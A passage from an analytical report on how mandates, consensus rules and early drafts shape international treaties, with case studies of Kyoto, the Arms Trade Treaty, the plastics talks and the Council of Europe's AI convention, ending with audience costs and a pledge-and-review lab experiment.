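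At the conference in Kyoto that December, governments tried twice more to get developing countries to accept limits. New Zealand proposed that they agree to take on limits in a later period, and they refused. A draft article would have let them accept limits voluntarily, but China, India and others objected, and the chair dropped it on the last night. Six senators sat on the American delegation, as Byrd (1998) told the Senate in *Global Climate Change*, so the US government had reminders of what the Senate wanted.

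The Kyoto Protocol kept the exclusion almost intact. The chair's draft of 7 December, UNFCCC's *Non-paper by the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1997), opens with a reference to the Berlin Mandate, which the final preamble repeats. Article 10 reaffirms the developing countries' existing commitments "without introducing any new commitments". The small island states' proposed 20 per cent cut, which negotiators had only promised to consider under the mandate, was not adopted. Industrialised countries instead accepted targets for 2008 to 2012 that together came to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

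A mandate clause that includes a proposal entitles its supporters only to a discussion, while one that excludes a subject lets any opponent object to raising it without discussing its merits. The exclusion also outlasted the negotiation it was written for. UNFCCC records show that when the protocol's parties turned to commitments for later periods in 2005, their decision again concerned only the industrialised countries listed in the convention's Annex I.

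The United States remained free to reject the result. It signed the protocol in 1998, but no president submitted it to the Senate. The mandate had ruled out the one change that might have made the treaty acceptable at home.

### Consensus in the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common standards for the international trade in conventional weapons. The UN General Assembly started work on it in 2006, and the United States, the largest exporter, voted against the process that year and again in 2008. *U.S. Supports Arms Trade Treaty Process* (Arms Control Today, 2009) reports that American officials indicated to the magazine that they would probably have supported the 2008 resolution if it had required consensus. In October 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would join the talks on the condition that they operate by consensus.

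*The arms trade treaty* (UN General Assembly, 2010), a resolution adopted in December 2009, called a treaty conference for 2012. The conference was to work "on the basis of consensus, to achieve a strong and robust treaty". This rule gave every state a veto, although the Assembly adopted the resolution by majority vote. According to the campaign site that published *Voting Record (A/RES/64/48)*, 151 states voted for it, one voted against, and 20 abstained.

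Critics objected to the consensus rule immediately. In Amnesty International's *US joins Arms Trade Treaty talks, but at high price* (2009), Amnesty and Oxfam warned that giving every state a veto would weaken the treaty. Supporters of consensus argued that an arms trade treaty needed common standards that the main exporters accepted. Both sides were focused on how the rule would affect the final vote, but it mattered earlier, when the preparatory committee had to write rules for the conference.

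The committee spent the last week of its work, in February 2012, on the rules for making decisions. A draft of 6 February would have required consensus only for the final text and allowed votes on matters of substance before then. A majority could then have settled the disputed articles one by one, leaving a government that disliked the result to choose between the whole text and no treaty, much as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Arms Control Association's *Delegates Adopt ATT Rules of Procedure* describes how the draft failed. Cuba and members of the Arab Group objected that it contradicted the 2009 resolution. Cuba added that the resolution did not distinguish between substance and procedure, so consensus had to apply to everything.

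Mexico, Norway and the Caribbean states wanted the opposite, a vote whenever consensus proved impossible, including on the treaty itself. The United States led a group with an intermediate position, which prevailed. Decisions on substance would require consensus, while procedural decisions could pass by a two-thirds majority once the conference president found that efforts to reach consensus were exhausted. The 2009 wording had left some details open, but it gave the opponents of voting a text to rely on. States that wanted votes on substance had to argue against a mandate that many of them had voted for.

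The conference opened in July 2012, and its president circulated a complete draft on 26 July, a day before the end. The United States then asked for more time, and Russia and China followed, according to the BBC's *UN global arms treaty talks end without agreement* (2012). The Arms Control Association (2012) noted that the American delegation had already secured its key positions and none of its remaining concerns was central. More than 90 countries said they had expected to adopt the draft that day. Some delegates blamed the American gun lobby and the approaching presidential election. The consensus rule allowed one government to stop a nearly finished text without having to say what would satisfy it.

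Supporters could have taken the draft straight to the General Assembly. Global Observatory's *The UN Conference on an Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) estimated that between half and three quarters of UN members might vote for an amended version by the end of the year. Nuland (2012), in *State Dept. on Outcome at Arms Trade Treaty Conference*, said that the United States opposed an Assembly vote on the existing text and wanted a second round of negotiations, again by consensus.

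In December 2012 the UN General Assembly called a final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty for March 2013, under the same rules and with the July draft as its basis. But the resolution also required the conference's president, the Australian diplomat Peter Woolcott, to report to the Assembly as soon as possible after the last day. In *Arms Trade Treaty*, Woolcott called this clause an "off-ramp" because it allowed delegations to take the text to the Assembly legitimately if consensus failed. Any delegation could still veto the text at the conference, but a veto no longer guaranteed that there would be no treaty.

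On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty. Mexico proposed adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN has no definition of consensus. *The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013) reports that several states backed the idea, that Russia and Iran objected, and that China and India opposed any manipulation of the rules. Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus. The conference then adopted its report to the Assembly by consensus (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Final United Nations Conference on the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2013).

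Five days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, so the three opponents had only delayed it. Their objection does not fit the simple model in the worked example, where a state that expects such a vote has no reason to block. They may have wanted to put their opposition on record, or to deny the treaty the standing that consensus would have given it. Cuba, which abstained, complained in the debate that some countries had forced a decision, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'*.

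The United States had changed its position on the use of a vote. *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* (Abramson, 2013) reports that the chief US negotiator, Thomas Countryman, saw no inconsistency. He said that consensus still protected American interests, but that a few states opposed to the treaty's whole purpose should not be able to block it in the end. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had warned in 2009 that Washington could not ensure that the conference would keep to consensus. The conference did so, but the General Assembly, which had set that rule for the conference, had never adopted it for its own decisions.

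The rule's effect on the treaty's content is less clear. Acheson and Fihn, who wrote for a disarmament campaign group, blame it for concessions that left the treaty with a narrow list of weapons and weak provisions on ammunition and transparency. Woolcott thinks that working towards consensus produced a sturdier text with almost universal acceptance. The drafts provide some evidence of what changed. The July 2012 draft required 65 ratifications for the treaty to take effect, and the final text required 50. Earlier drafts allowed amendments only by consensus, while the final text allows them by a three-quarters majority after six years.

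These changes made the treaty easier to bring into force and to strengthen, and states agreed to them after the Assembly had made a vote possible. This is what one would expect if the prospect of a vote weakened the sceptics' bargaining position. But by then the American election was also over and delegates had had eight months to study the draft, and the comparison cannot separate these possible causes.

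The vote also could not make any state join. The United States signed the treaty in September 2013 and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify. New Zealand's negotiator, Dell Higgie, told Abramson that many governments still prefer a veto to a vote. The states discussing autonomous weapons have kept the consensus rule.

### The unsettled voting rule in the plastics talks

The committee negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution has draft rules that allow a vote, but its members have never agreed that they may use them. The UN Environment Assembly ordered the talks in March 2022. A working group met in Dakar from 30 May to 1 June that year to prepare for them, and the secretariat gave it draft rules to consider. *Comparison Table on the Rules of Procedures to negotiate a Plastics Treaty* (2022) shows that the secretariat took most of the wording from the earlier talks on the Minamata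 Convention, which deals with mercury.

The UN Environment Programme's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) contains the text produced in Dakar. Under Rule 38, members must make every effort to agree on substance by consensus. If all efforts fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. A simple majority decides procedural matters, but if members disagree about whether a matter is procedural, that question also requires a two-thirds majority.

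The Dakar group bracketed text in rule 37, on how many votes a body such as the European Union may cast for its member states, but left rule 38 unbracketed. One version of rule 37 counted all the member states taking part in the committee, while others counted only those accredited and present at the session, or at the moment of the vote. The disagreement was limited, and the United States and the EU jointly offered compromise wording, but members could not settle it at the committee's first session, in Uruguay in late 2022. They therefore put off adopting the rules and applied the whole draft provisionally.

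That postponement gave opponents of voting another chance to contest it. When the committee met in Paris in May 2023 to start on the substance, Saudi Arabia, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged rule 38 itself. Bryce (2026) reports in *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that the Saudi delegation refused to move on until the committee had bracketed the rule. Eswatini, Rwanda, South Korea, New Zealand and several others wanted to keep both the vote and the provisional use of the rules, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a daily record of environmental talks. The argument took up two of the session's five days.

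The committee ended the dispute with an agreed statement about the first paragraph of rule 38. Members noted that they held differing views on the paragraph and that its provisional use had been "a subject of debate". If anyone invokes it before the committee formally adopts the rules, members "will recall this lack of agreement". Bryce describes this as, in effect, bracketing the rule. But the paragraph was not formally bracketed. UNEP's 2024 document still prints it without brackets, and the Chair confirmed that the draft rules continued to apply. A delegation could still ask for a vote, but its opponents would then cite the statement, and the committee would spend its time on whether it could vote at all.

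No one has called a vote on substance. Sessions in Busan in late 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty, and the Chair resigned. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Bryce that even the possibility of a vote would have made states negotiate seriously, because none wants to be on the losing side. The changed fallback in the worked example has the same effect. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of environmental justice groups and unions, feared that outvoted countries would leave. Bryce, who followed the talks for three years, doubts that voting could have closed such a wide gap.

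The numbers support some of that doubt. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, and Bryce counts 184 in the talks. If all 184 voted yes or no, a production clause would need 123 votes to reach two thirds, and it would fail. But under the draft rules, abstentions do not count. With 100 votes in favour, the clause would pass if no more than 50 members voted against it. Supporters would therefore need to persuade undecided countries to abstain, which is much easier than winning their votes.

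Climate diplomats have faced the same uncertainty since the 1990s, when oil-producing states blocked agreement on the voting rule for the UN climate convention. The Kyoto conference therefore had to adopt its protocol by consensus, so the developing countries' refusal was decisive regardless of what the Berlin Mandate contained.

In late 2026 the plastics committee still has no agreed voting rule. At a one-day session on 7 February, it elected officers, including a new Chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, but held no substantive negotiations, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. IPEN, a network of groups campaigning against toxic chemicals, had urged members beforehand to stop treating consensus as the only option. It pointed out that the committee had already voted once, in 2023, though that vote was to choose officers. In June Cordano told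 The New Indian Express (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*) that he expected adoption by consensus. The next formal session is in Nairobi in March 2027.

Members also disagree about what the mandate covers. The 2022 resolution calls for a treaty that addresses the full life cycle of plastic, including production, but a paper Cordano wrote for the talks offers wording that would exclude production, or levels of production, from the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report of 5 December, quotes people on both sides who appeal to the mandate. Senegal's delegate thinks the resolution defines the scope clearly enough. An American industry association argues that the mandate is to end plastic pollution, not to rewrite the rules on chemicals. As with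 the small islands' proposal in Berlin, putting a subject into a mandate has not secured it a place in the treaty.

### Do mandates matter, or only the power behind them?

A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still deny that mandates and rules have any effect. Developing countries had the power to block new commitments in Berlin in 1995 and still had it in Kyoto in 1997. The United States obtained a consensus rule in 2009 because no one wanted an arms treaty without the largest exporter. On this view, a mandate only reflects which states were strong enough to insist on its terms, and a large enough majority will bypass it when it no longer suits them, as happened with the arms treaty in April 2013.

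The objection is right about where mandates come from, but mandates may still have an effect afterwards, because interests and governments change while the text stays the same. Cases in which an influential state changes its mind after the mandate is in place are therefore useful for testing this. If the mandate has an effect of its own, the outcome should lag behind the new balance of power, or the state should have to make concessions to get the change it wants. If only power matters, neither should happen.

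The Kyoto negotiations do not clearly show that a mandate can bind later talks. The 1995 Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries, and by 1997 the United States wanted to remove this exclusion but failed. The mandate may explain that failure, but so may the developing countries' continued opposition, since they could have vetoed new commitments without any mandate. At most, the mandate spared them from having to defend their refusal on its merits.

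The Arms Trade Treaty is better evidence. The United States had demanded the consensus rule to protect itself. By March 2013 it wanted the treaty, but three much weaker states used the rule to block a text that the United States and more than 150 others would soon vote for. Power alone does not explain why they could block it, but it helps explain why the block lasted only five days. To overcome it, the majority also needed the reporting clause that states had put into the resolution three months earlier. The rule delayed adoption only briefly, and its larger effect, if there was one, was the concessions that governments had made over the previous three years to avoid a veto.

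Acheson and Fihn compare talks held with and without a consensus rule. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 in talks outside the rule, while the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which requires consensus, had not started negotiating on disarmament in over fifteen years. But the governments that left the consensus bodies were mostly the ones that already wanted a ban, so their success may owe as much to which states took part as to how they voted.

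A fairer test would use rules that states did not choose to suit their own interests. The plastics talks come close, because the secretariat copied the voting clause from an earlier treaty process before the main disputes had formed. Researchers could compare the texts produced by committees with similar members and disagreements, some with an inherited voting clause and some without. They could also search meeting records for proposals that had enough support to pass but failed because someone objected that they were outside the mandate. A substantial number of such failures would be hard to explain by power alone.

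Until someone does that work, the best evidence is how hard governments fight over these decisions. Saudi Arabia and its allies gave up two days of a five-day session to weaken a clause that no one had yet used. The United States made its participation in the arms talks conditional on a few words about procedure. Governments can misjudge what matters, but those with long negotiating experience evidently do not regard the rules as a formality.

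## How early drafts become the default, and what survived in the Council of Europe's AI convention

Mandates and voting rules limit what negotiators can agree on, but the treaty's wording comes from drafts. A draft usually becomes harder to change as the talks go on, and parts of it may in practice no longer be open to change before anyone has consented to them.

### How wording gains force

Suppose that one government proposes the university exemption mentioned earlier for the training-run reporting treaty, and several others propose rules without it. The exemption might then move through the talks like this:

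| Stage | Where the exemption stands | What its opponents have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governments send in proposals | In one government's paper | Send in a paper of their own |
| The secretariat compiles them | In brackets, beside the alternatives | Check that their alternative is in the document |
| The chair writes a single text | In Article 6, with no alternative | Object, and offer other wording |
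| Delegates read the text article by article | Free of brackets, if nobody objects | Speak when Article 6 comes up |
| Later readings | Among the passages delegates regard as settled | Persuade the others to reopen it |

The opponents' task changes most when the chair's text, a draft by the person presiding, replaces the compilation of states' proposals as the text that states amend. In the compilation, the exemption and its alternatives have equal standing. Once the chair has chosen one, its opponents must explain why the meeting should spend time on the point.

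Delegations may not know why the chair chose a particular sentence in the draft, because they often tell the chair in private what they could accept without telling each other. The sentence may be there because most governments want it, because the chair thinks it a fair trade for something else, or because the secretariat copied it from an older treaty.

Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, wrote that such a text has no status and implies no commitment, yet is likely to have a substantial influence on the final agreement. It draws states away from their opening positions towards a common one, but it is useful only if it reflects the main trends of opinion. A chair therefore has little freedom where most governments want the same thing, and much more where they are divided or have not thought about the question.

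When delegates go through a draft, they commonly treat a passage as settled for the time being if nobody objects to it. A delegation may say nothing because it agrees, because it does not care, because its capital has sent no instructions, or because it has too few people to cover every meeting. The next draft looks the same in each case. Delegates then concentrate on the bracketed text, and anyone who wants to change an unbracketed paragraph also has to explain why they did not object earlier.

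### "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed"

Negotiators often protect themselves with the formula "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", which makes their acceptance of any clause conditional on the whole text. A government can then concede a point on incident reporting early without fearing that the others will keep the concession and give nothing back later. It can also reject the complete treaty without breaking its word.

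The formula gives much weaker protection against a single unwelcome clause. Suppose State B would gain 2 points from removing the university exemption, but if it reopens that clause, other governments will reopen two clauses that B likes, each worth 3 points to it. If B has an even chance of losing each of them, it loses 3 points on average, so it does better to leave the exemption alone even if it is certain to win on universities. B gains on average from reopening the clause only if removing the exemption is worth more than 3 points to it.

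Other governments can make the same calculation, so a clause that most of them mildly dislike may stay in the text unless they act together. A government with one very strong objection can still use the formula effectively. Time pressure also makes it harder to reopen a clause. On the last day of a conference, a delegation may be fully entitled to revisit Article 6 but have no realistic chance of doing so.

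### Two conferences without an agreed draft

The law of the sea conference of 1973 to 1982 shows that starting without a prepared text does not keep the options open for long. Koh notes in *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III* that states gave the preparatory work to a 91-member committee with open-ended meetings rather than to a small expert body. The committee produced a long list of issues and many rival proposals, but no single text.

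Delegates at the 1975 session in Geneva spent six weeks in deadlock before they asked the chairs of the three main committees for a single negotiating text, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. The chairs had no instructions on substance. An account published by the United Nations (2014) explains that they could choose among the proposals or write their own text, and that delegations later found the result hard to change. For the next two years, the chairs and the conference president largely decided whether to revise it.

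After 1977 the conference agreed that its officers would change the text only if a proposed change had "widespread and substantial support". Wording that half the delegates disliked would therefore stay if the other half wanted to keep it. Existing wording normally has an advantage because of habit and convenience, but here a rule protected it. Delegates accepted this rule because the articles formed a package, and changing one could upset a bargain over another.

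The UN conference on the law of the sea adopted its convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States asked for the vote and opposed the text, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. It had worked on the chairs' drafts for seven years, but that had not committed it to accepting the result.

The 1998 Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court started with a complete draft statute from its preparatory committee, but the draft had well over a thousand square brackets. Delegates had five weeks to resolve them. Some of the hardest questions, such as whether the court could try nationals of states that had not joined, were still open in the last few days.

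Brackets in the draft had kept the options open for years, but delegates ran out of time to choose among them. Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the main negotiating committee, then put forward a complete package. India and the United States proposed amendments on the final day, and the other delegates voted not to consider them. The conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. A chair wrote the decisive text at both conferences, but governments had years to contest it at the law of the sea conference and only hours in Rome.

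### The ad hoc committee of 2019 to 2021

The Council of Europe's AI convention allows a closer test because its preparatory-stage recommendations, four successive drafts and the adopted treaty are all public.

The Committee of Ministers, made up of member governments, set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Governments did the work together with civil society groups, academics and companies. Meanwhile, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) supported the ad hoc committee and called for a binding instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and address everyone involved.

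The ad hoc committee's first main product was the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020). The committee argued for a treaty partly on the grounds that no country wants to put its own companies at a disadvantage by being the only one to ban a harmful use of AI. *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, a summary of the study, quotes the committee's view that an international agreement on "red lines" could address this concern. The red lines might cover uses such as remote biometric recognition and covert manipulation.

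After a public consultation in spring 2021, the committee (CAHAI) agreed on its recommendations that December. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022) lists what a treaty should cover and how, usually in phrases such as "the CAHAI recommends", but contains no treaty articles. The main recommendation was a legally binding treaty of general principles for all sectors, with more detailed instruments to follow where necessary.

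Several recommendations were quite demanding. The committee recommended that the treaty apply to both public and private actors, sort AI systems into risk classes, allow states to ban those with unacceptable risks, and give people affected by AI decisions a right to an effective remedy. It put off other decisions. The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from the Council's work, but the committee could not settle whether the treaty should cover national security and recommended further consideration.

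The committee also wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. It pointed to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which then had 66 parties, many of them outside Europe.

### The negotiating committee and its closed drafting group

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 with a mandate to negotiate, which ended the preparatory stage. The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States was one of the 11.

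Within months, the committee's chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, proposed a complete text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It followed most of the earlier recommendations and went further in places. The ad hoc committee had wanted states to have the option of a ban, and had named biometric surveillance and social scoring as uses that needed attention. Schneider's draft would have banned certain forms of both outright.

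The committee then moved the drafting into a group open only to potential parties to the treaty. How this happened is disputed. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv, based on anonymous sources, that the United States asked for a closed group to keep countries' positions from becoming public. According to that report, the committee never formally decided the matter, but the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision.

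The Council of Europe's official *Meeting Report* (2023), on a session held that January, instead treats the closed group as a decision the committee had taken the previous September. Six or seven observers (the report lists one name twice) had written to Schneider to object, and asked to join the group or at least watch it. Four member states supported closer observation. Schneider replied that the committee had already decided, and invited the voting members to consider whether to revise the decision. They upheld it.

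Whatever happened in September, supporters of an open group now had to overturn an entry in the minutes. Existing wording can make a procedure harder to change, just as it does a treaty article.

Schneider also argued that civil society had been heavily involved in the ad hoc committee and its views had gone into the drafts. Under his arrangement, observers could attend a plenary before and after every drafting session, and would receive each new text with an explanation of the changes. This gave them a regular chance to comment, but Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) called the closed drafting a breach of the negotiating committee's terms of reference. Outside groups had more access while the ad hoc committee was writing recommendations than when governments were choosing the words of the treaty.

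Schneider had finished the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) only the week before the January session, and he regretted that delegations had received it so late. He told them they only had to consider whether the text, and especially the order of its chapters, could serve as a basis for the work, and did not have to comment on the substance. The committee agreed to use it as the new starting point, "without prejudice" to anyone's position on the substance.

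The reservation was genuine, but the new draft already differed in substance from the old one. It no longer contained the outright bans, and Schneider had replaced the duty to adopt a common method of assessing risk with a duty to give companies and other users guidance. A delegation that preferred the earlier version would now have to ask for it to be restored.

Two weeks later, a group of civil society organisations asked for the ad hoc committee's recommendations to be the baseline for later text, but the committee had already chosen a different one. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) shows that the organisations understood how much a starting point matters.

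After the first reading, Schneider rewrote much of the text again. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated July, uses asterisks to mark provisions that he had proposed and the committee had not yet discussed. Asterisks appear beside 21 of the 34 articles, including all of the first 16, which contain nearly all the substance. The committee had preliminarily agreed mainly on matters such as amendments, signature and withdrawal.

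Governments meanwhile disagreed about what the treaty should cover. *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv article of June 2023, described an American-led push to exclude private companies. The December version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), offered three options on private companies and four on national security. The governments chose among them in a third and final reading, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

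### What became of the early recommendations

The table compares the ad hoc committee's recommendations of 2021 with the treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024).

| Subject | Recommended in 2021 | Adopted in 2024 | Result | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same coverage as public bodies | Full coverage only if they act for public authorities; for the rest, each party chooses how to address the risks | Weakened | The United States and others, according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk* |
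| National security | Left open; defence excluded | Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security; defence excluded | Settled in favour of an exemption | Some participating governments |
| Bans or moratoria | States should be able to ban uses with unacceptable risks | Each party must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed | Weakened | The chair dropped outright bans after delegations commented on his first draft |
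| Risk assessment | Risk classes, with a full assessment for risky systems | A duty to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, without fixed classes | Duty survived, classes vanished | The chair proposed a separate, non-binding method, and the committee agreed |
| Remedies | Effective remedy, human review of public decisions, choice of dealing with a human | Effective remedy where international law already requires one, and a way to complain | Remedy weakened, human review and choice vanished | Some governments wanted discretion to restrict access |

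No subject disappeared altogether, but none came through at full strength either. The drafts in between show when the wording changed.

**Private companies.** The first two drafts applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. In July 2023 Schneider proposed a scope clause that did not mention the distinction. By December, one option still covered public and private actors equally. Another applied the treaty to public authorities and asked parties to take "appropriate steps" on private actors. A third covered both but let parties deal with private companies progressively.

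The final compromise is in Article 3. Marcu (2024) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must address the risks but can choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. CAIDP, an AI policy advocacy group, reports in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that the parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal coverage and saw a potential loophole.

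**National security.** Schneider's first draft excluded only national defence from the treaty. Governments could cite national security to restrict some individual rights, such as the right to human review, but not to exempt themselves from the treaty. Civil society groups were already campaigning against a general exemption in July 2023, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

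All four options in the December draft gave governments some latitude for national security, so negotiators were left to argue about the conditions. Three of the options limited that latitude to "essential" national security interests. The adopted treaty omits that word but still requires exempted activities to comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The early draft had favoured opponents of an exemption, but the preparatory stage had given them no recommendation to cite.

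**Bans or moratoria.** Schneider's proposed bans of June 2022 were dropped after about six months. His next draft required states only to make a ban or moratorium possible where a national authority thought it necessary, close to what the ad hoc committee had recommended. The December draft had a similar clause in a fully bracketed article. The final wording requires a government to consider whether a ban is needed, so a government that decides against one every time still complies.

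The risk assessment provision changed between drafts, but it did not simply get weaker each time. The June 2022 draft would have required states to base their risk assessments on a common method in an appendix, which was still blank. The January 2023 draft asked them mainly to provide guidance. At its session that month, the committee agreed to write the detailed method as a separate, non-binding document, but left open what the treaty itself would require.

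Six months later Schneider again proposed a binding duty, with eight requirements such as keeping records and testing systems before first use. The treaty includes much of that list, so a weak draft can become stronger if the chair and enough governments want it to.

The ad hoc committee recommended a right to human review for decisions by public authorities, and Schneider's first two drafts extended it to any AI decision that affected human rights. In June 2023, *EU's AI ambitions at risk* reported that some governments wanted discretion to restrict access to remedies, and that some wanted to turn rights into more general principles. In July, Schneider replaced the right to human review with "effective procedural guarantees" in accordance with existing law. By December, the draft no longer included the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine.

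A right to complain to the authorities fared better. It was in brackets in December and is now in Article 14. Brackets show only that someone objects to the text, and its supporters may still win the argument.

### How much the early drafts mattered

Whistleblower protection best shows how leaving a provision out of early drafts can hurt its chances. The ad hoc committee recommended it in 2021, but Schneider, the chair, left it out of his first three drafts. Its supporters got a bracketed article into the December 2023 text, but the final treaty has no such article. If Schneider had included it from the start, its opponents would have had to ask for its removal. They might still have succeeded, since other recommendations that he did include failed.

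At the other extreme, a clause that allows parties to protect people more than the treaty requires has the same wording in all four drafts and in the adopted text. It places no burden on any party, so its survival is weak evidence of how much early drafts constrain the final text.

The definition of an AI system changed completely. Schneider's 2023 drafts defined one as an algorithmic system that uses statistics or other mathematics. In December the committee switched to a definition very close to the one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had updated the month before. Many of the same governments had just accepted the OECD's wording, which made it a more attractive default than the chair's.

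The strongest evidence against the power of early wording is the coverage of private companies. The ad hoc committee and the parliamentary assembly supported it, and two successive drafts included it, but it did not last. The United States took part without a vote because it was not a member of the Council of Europe, but it could refuse to sign, and many members wanted its signature. Early wording seems to have lasted where its opponents did not care very much, but not where they cared a great deal and the other states needed them.

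The preparatory stage contributed to that result, in a way its participants may not have intended. The ad hoc committee had recommended a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. That recommendation survived, and it brought in governments that opposed some of the committee's other recommendations. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise traces the treaty's uneven treatment of public and private actors to the context of its negotiation. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI* argues that the ad hoc committee wanted global reach only if the organisation's standards were fully respected. The committee had referred to states that share those standards, but it had not said what should happen if such a state wanted lower ones.

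The drafts alone cannot show why each passage changed. Schneider, the chair, may have dropped a clause because a government asked him to, or because he expected one to object. Statewatch published the first draft with governments' written comments, which researchers could match to the changes in the next version. If he mostly removed what several governments had opposed, he was following their views, but if he also removed passages that nobody had criticised, he had more influence of his own.

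### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states had signed separately.

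As of the October list, only the EU had ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The treaty also cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, and even if four more governments had ratified the day after the October list, it could not enter into force before February 2027.

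The few declarations made so far show what the compromise on private companies permits. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies in full. The EU will do the same through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The United States signed on the first day but has not declared how it would treat private companies, and it does not have to until it ratifies.

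## What it costs a state to abandon an early position

Leaving preparatory talks is usually lawful, but a government that expects serious political damage from leaving may stay in a process it would rather quit.

### Four ways leaving can hurt

The government imagined earlier campaigned for the training-run reporting treaty for two years and then walked out. The next time it offers a later concession in exchange for an immediate one, other governments may refuse to make theirs first. This loss of reputation should be greatest when the promise was specific, the breach is obvious and the same governments will soon need each other again. The damage is smaller when new leaders break a predecessor's promise, because this reveals little about whether they keep their own.

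The government may also face criticism at home. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who make a public threat and then back down incur "audience costs". Backing down lets domestic opponents accuse a leader of damaging the country's "credibility, face or honor", as *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) summarises the argument. Foreign governments have more reason to believe the threat because the leader would suffer for abandoning it. The same reasoning could apply to a minister who campaigned publicly for a treaty. But few voters have heard of any preparatory committee, and where voters dislike the proposed treaty, abandoning it may be popular.

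A state that leaves the talks also loses influence over the text if the others continue. This loss matters most when the others can adopt the treaty without that state and the new rules will affect its companies anyway. It matters little if the talks would collapse after the state left, or if the others need the state so much that they keep drafting with its objections in mind.

Finally, abandoning a position can undo the deals linked to it. If another government accepted strict reporting rules in exchange for access to advanced chips, it may drop the rules when the chips do not arrive. The threat to withdraw is strong while each side still has something to withhold. Governments have usually completed few such trades early in the preparatory stage, so they have less to lose.

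### Pledges in laboratory games

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether criticism from peers makes people do more. Its game was based on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own emission targets and have their progress reviewed. The players were 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 39 groups of five.

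Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or pay them into a common fund. Every chip in the fund earned each player 5 cents. If a group paid in 50 chips or fewer, all its members lost €20. Above 50, the probability of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group paid in all 100 chips.

Each red chip paid in above 50 reduced the risk by two percentage points, which was worth an average of 40 cents to each player. With the 5-cent return, paying in the chip earned its owner 45 cents and the whole group €2.25, but cost the owner €1. The group therefore did best if everyone paid in everything, but each player did better by keeping the red chips.

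The players first proposed targets for their group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and paid in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two payments or at the end. They used the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect earnings.

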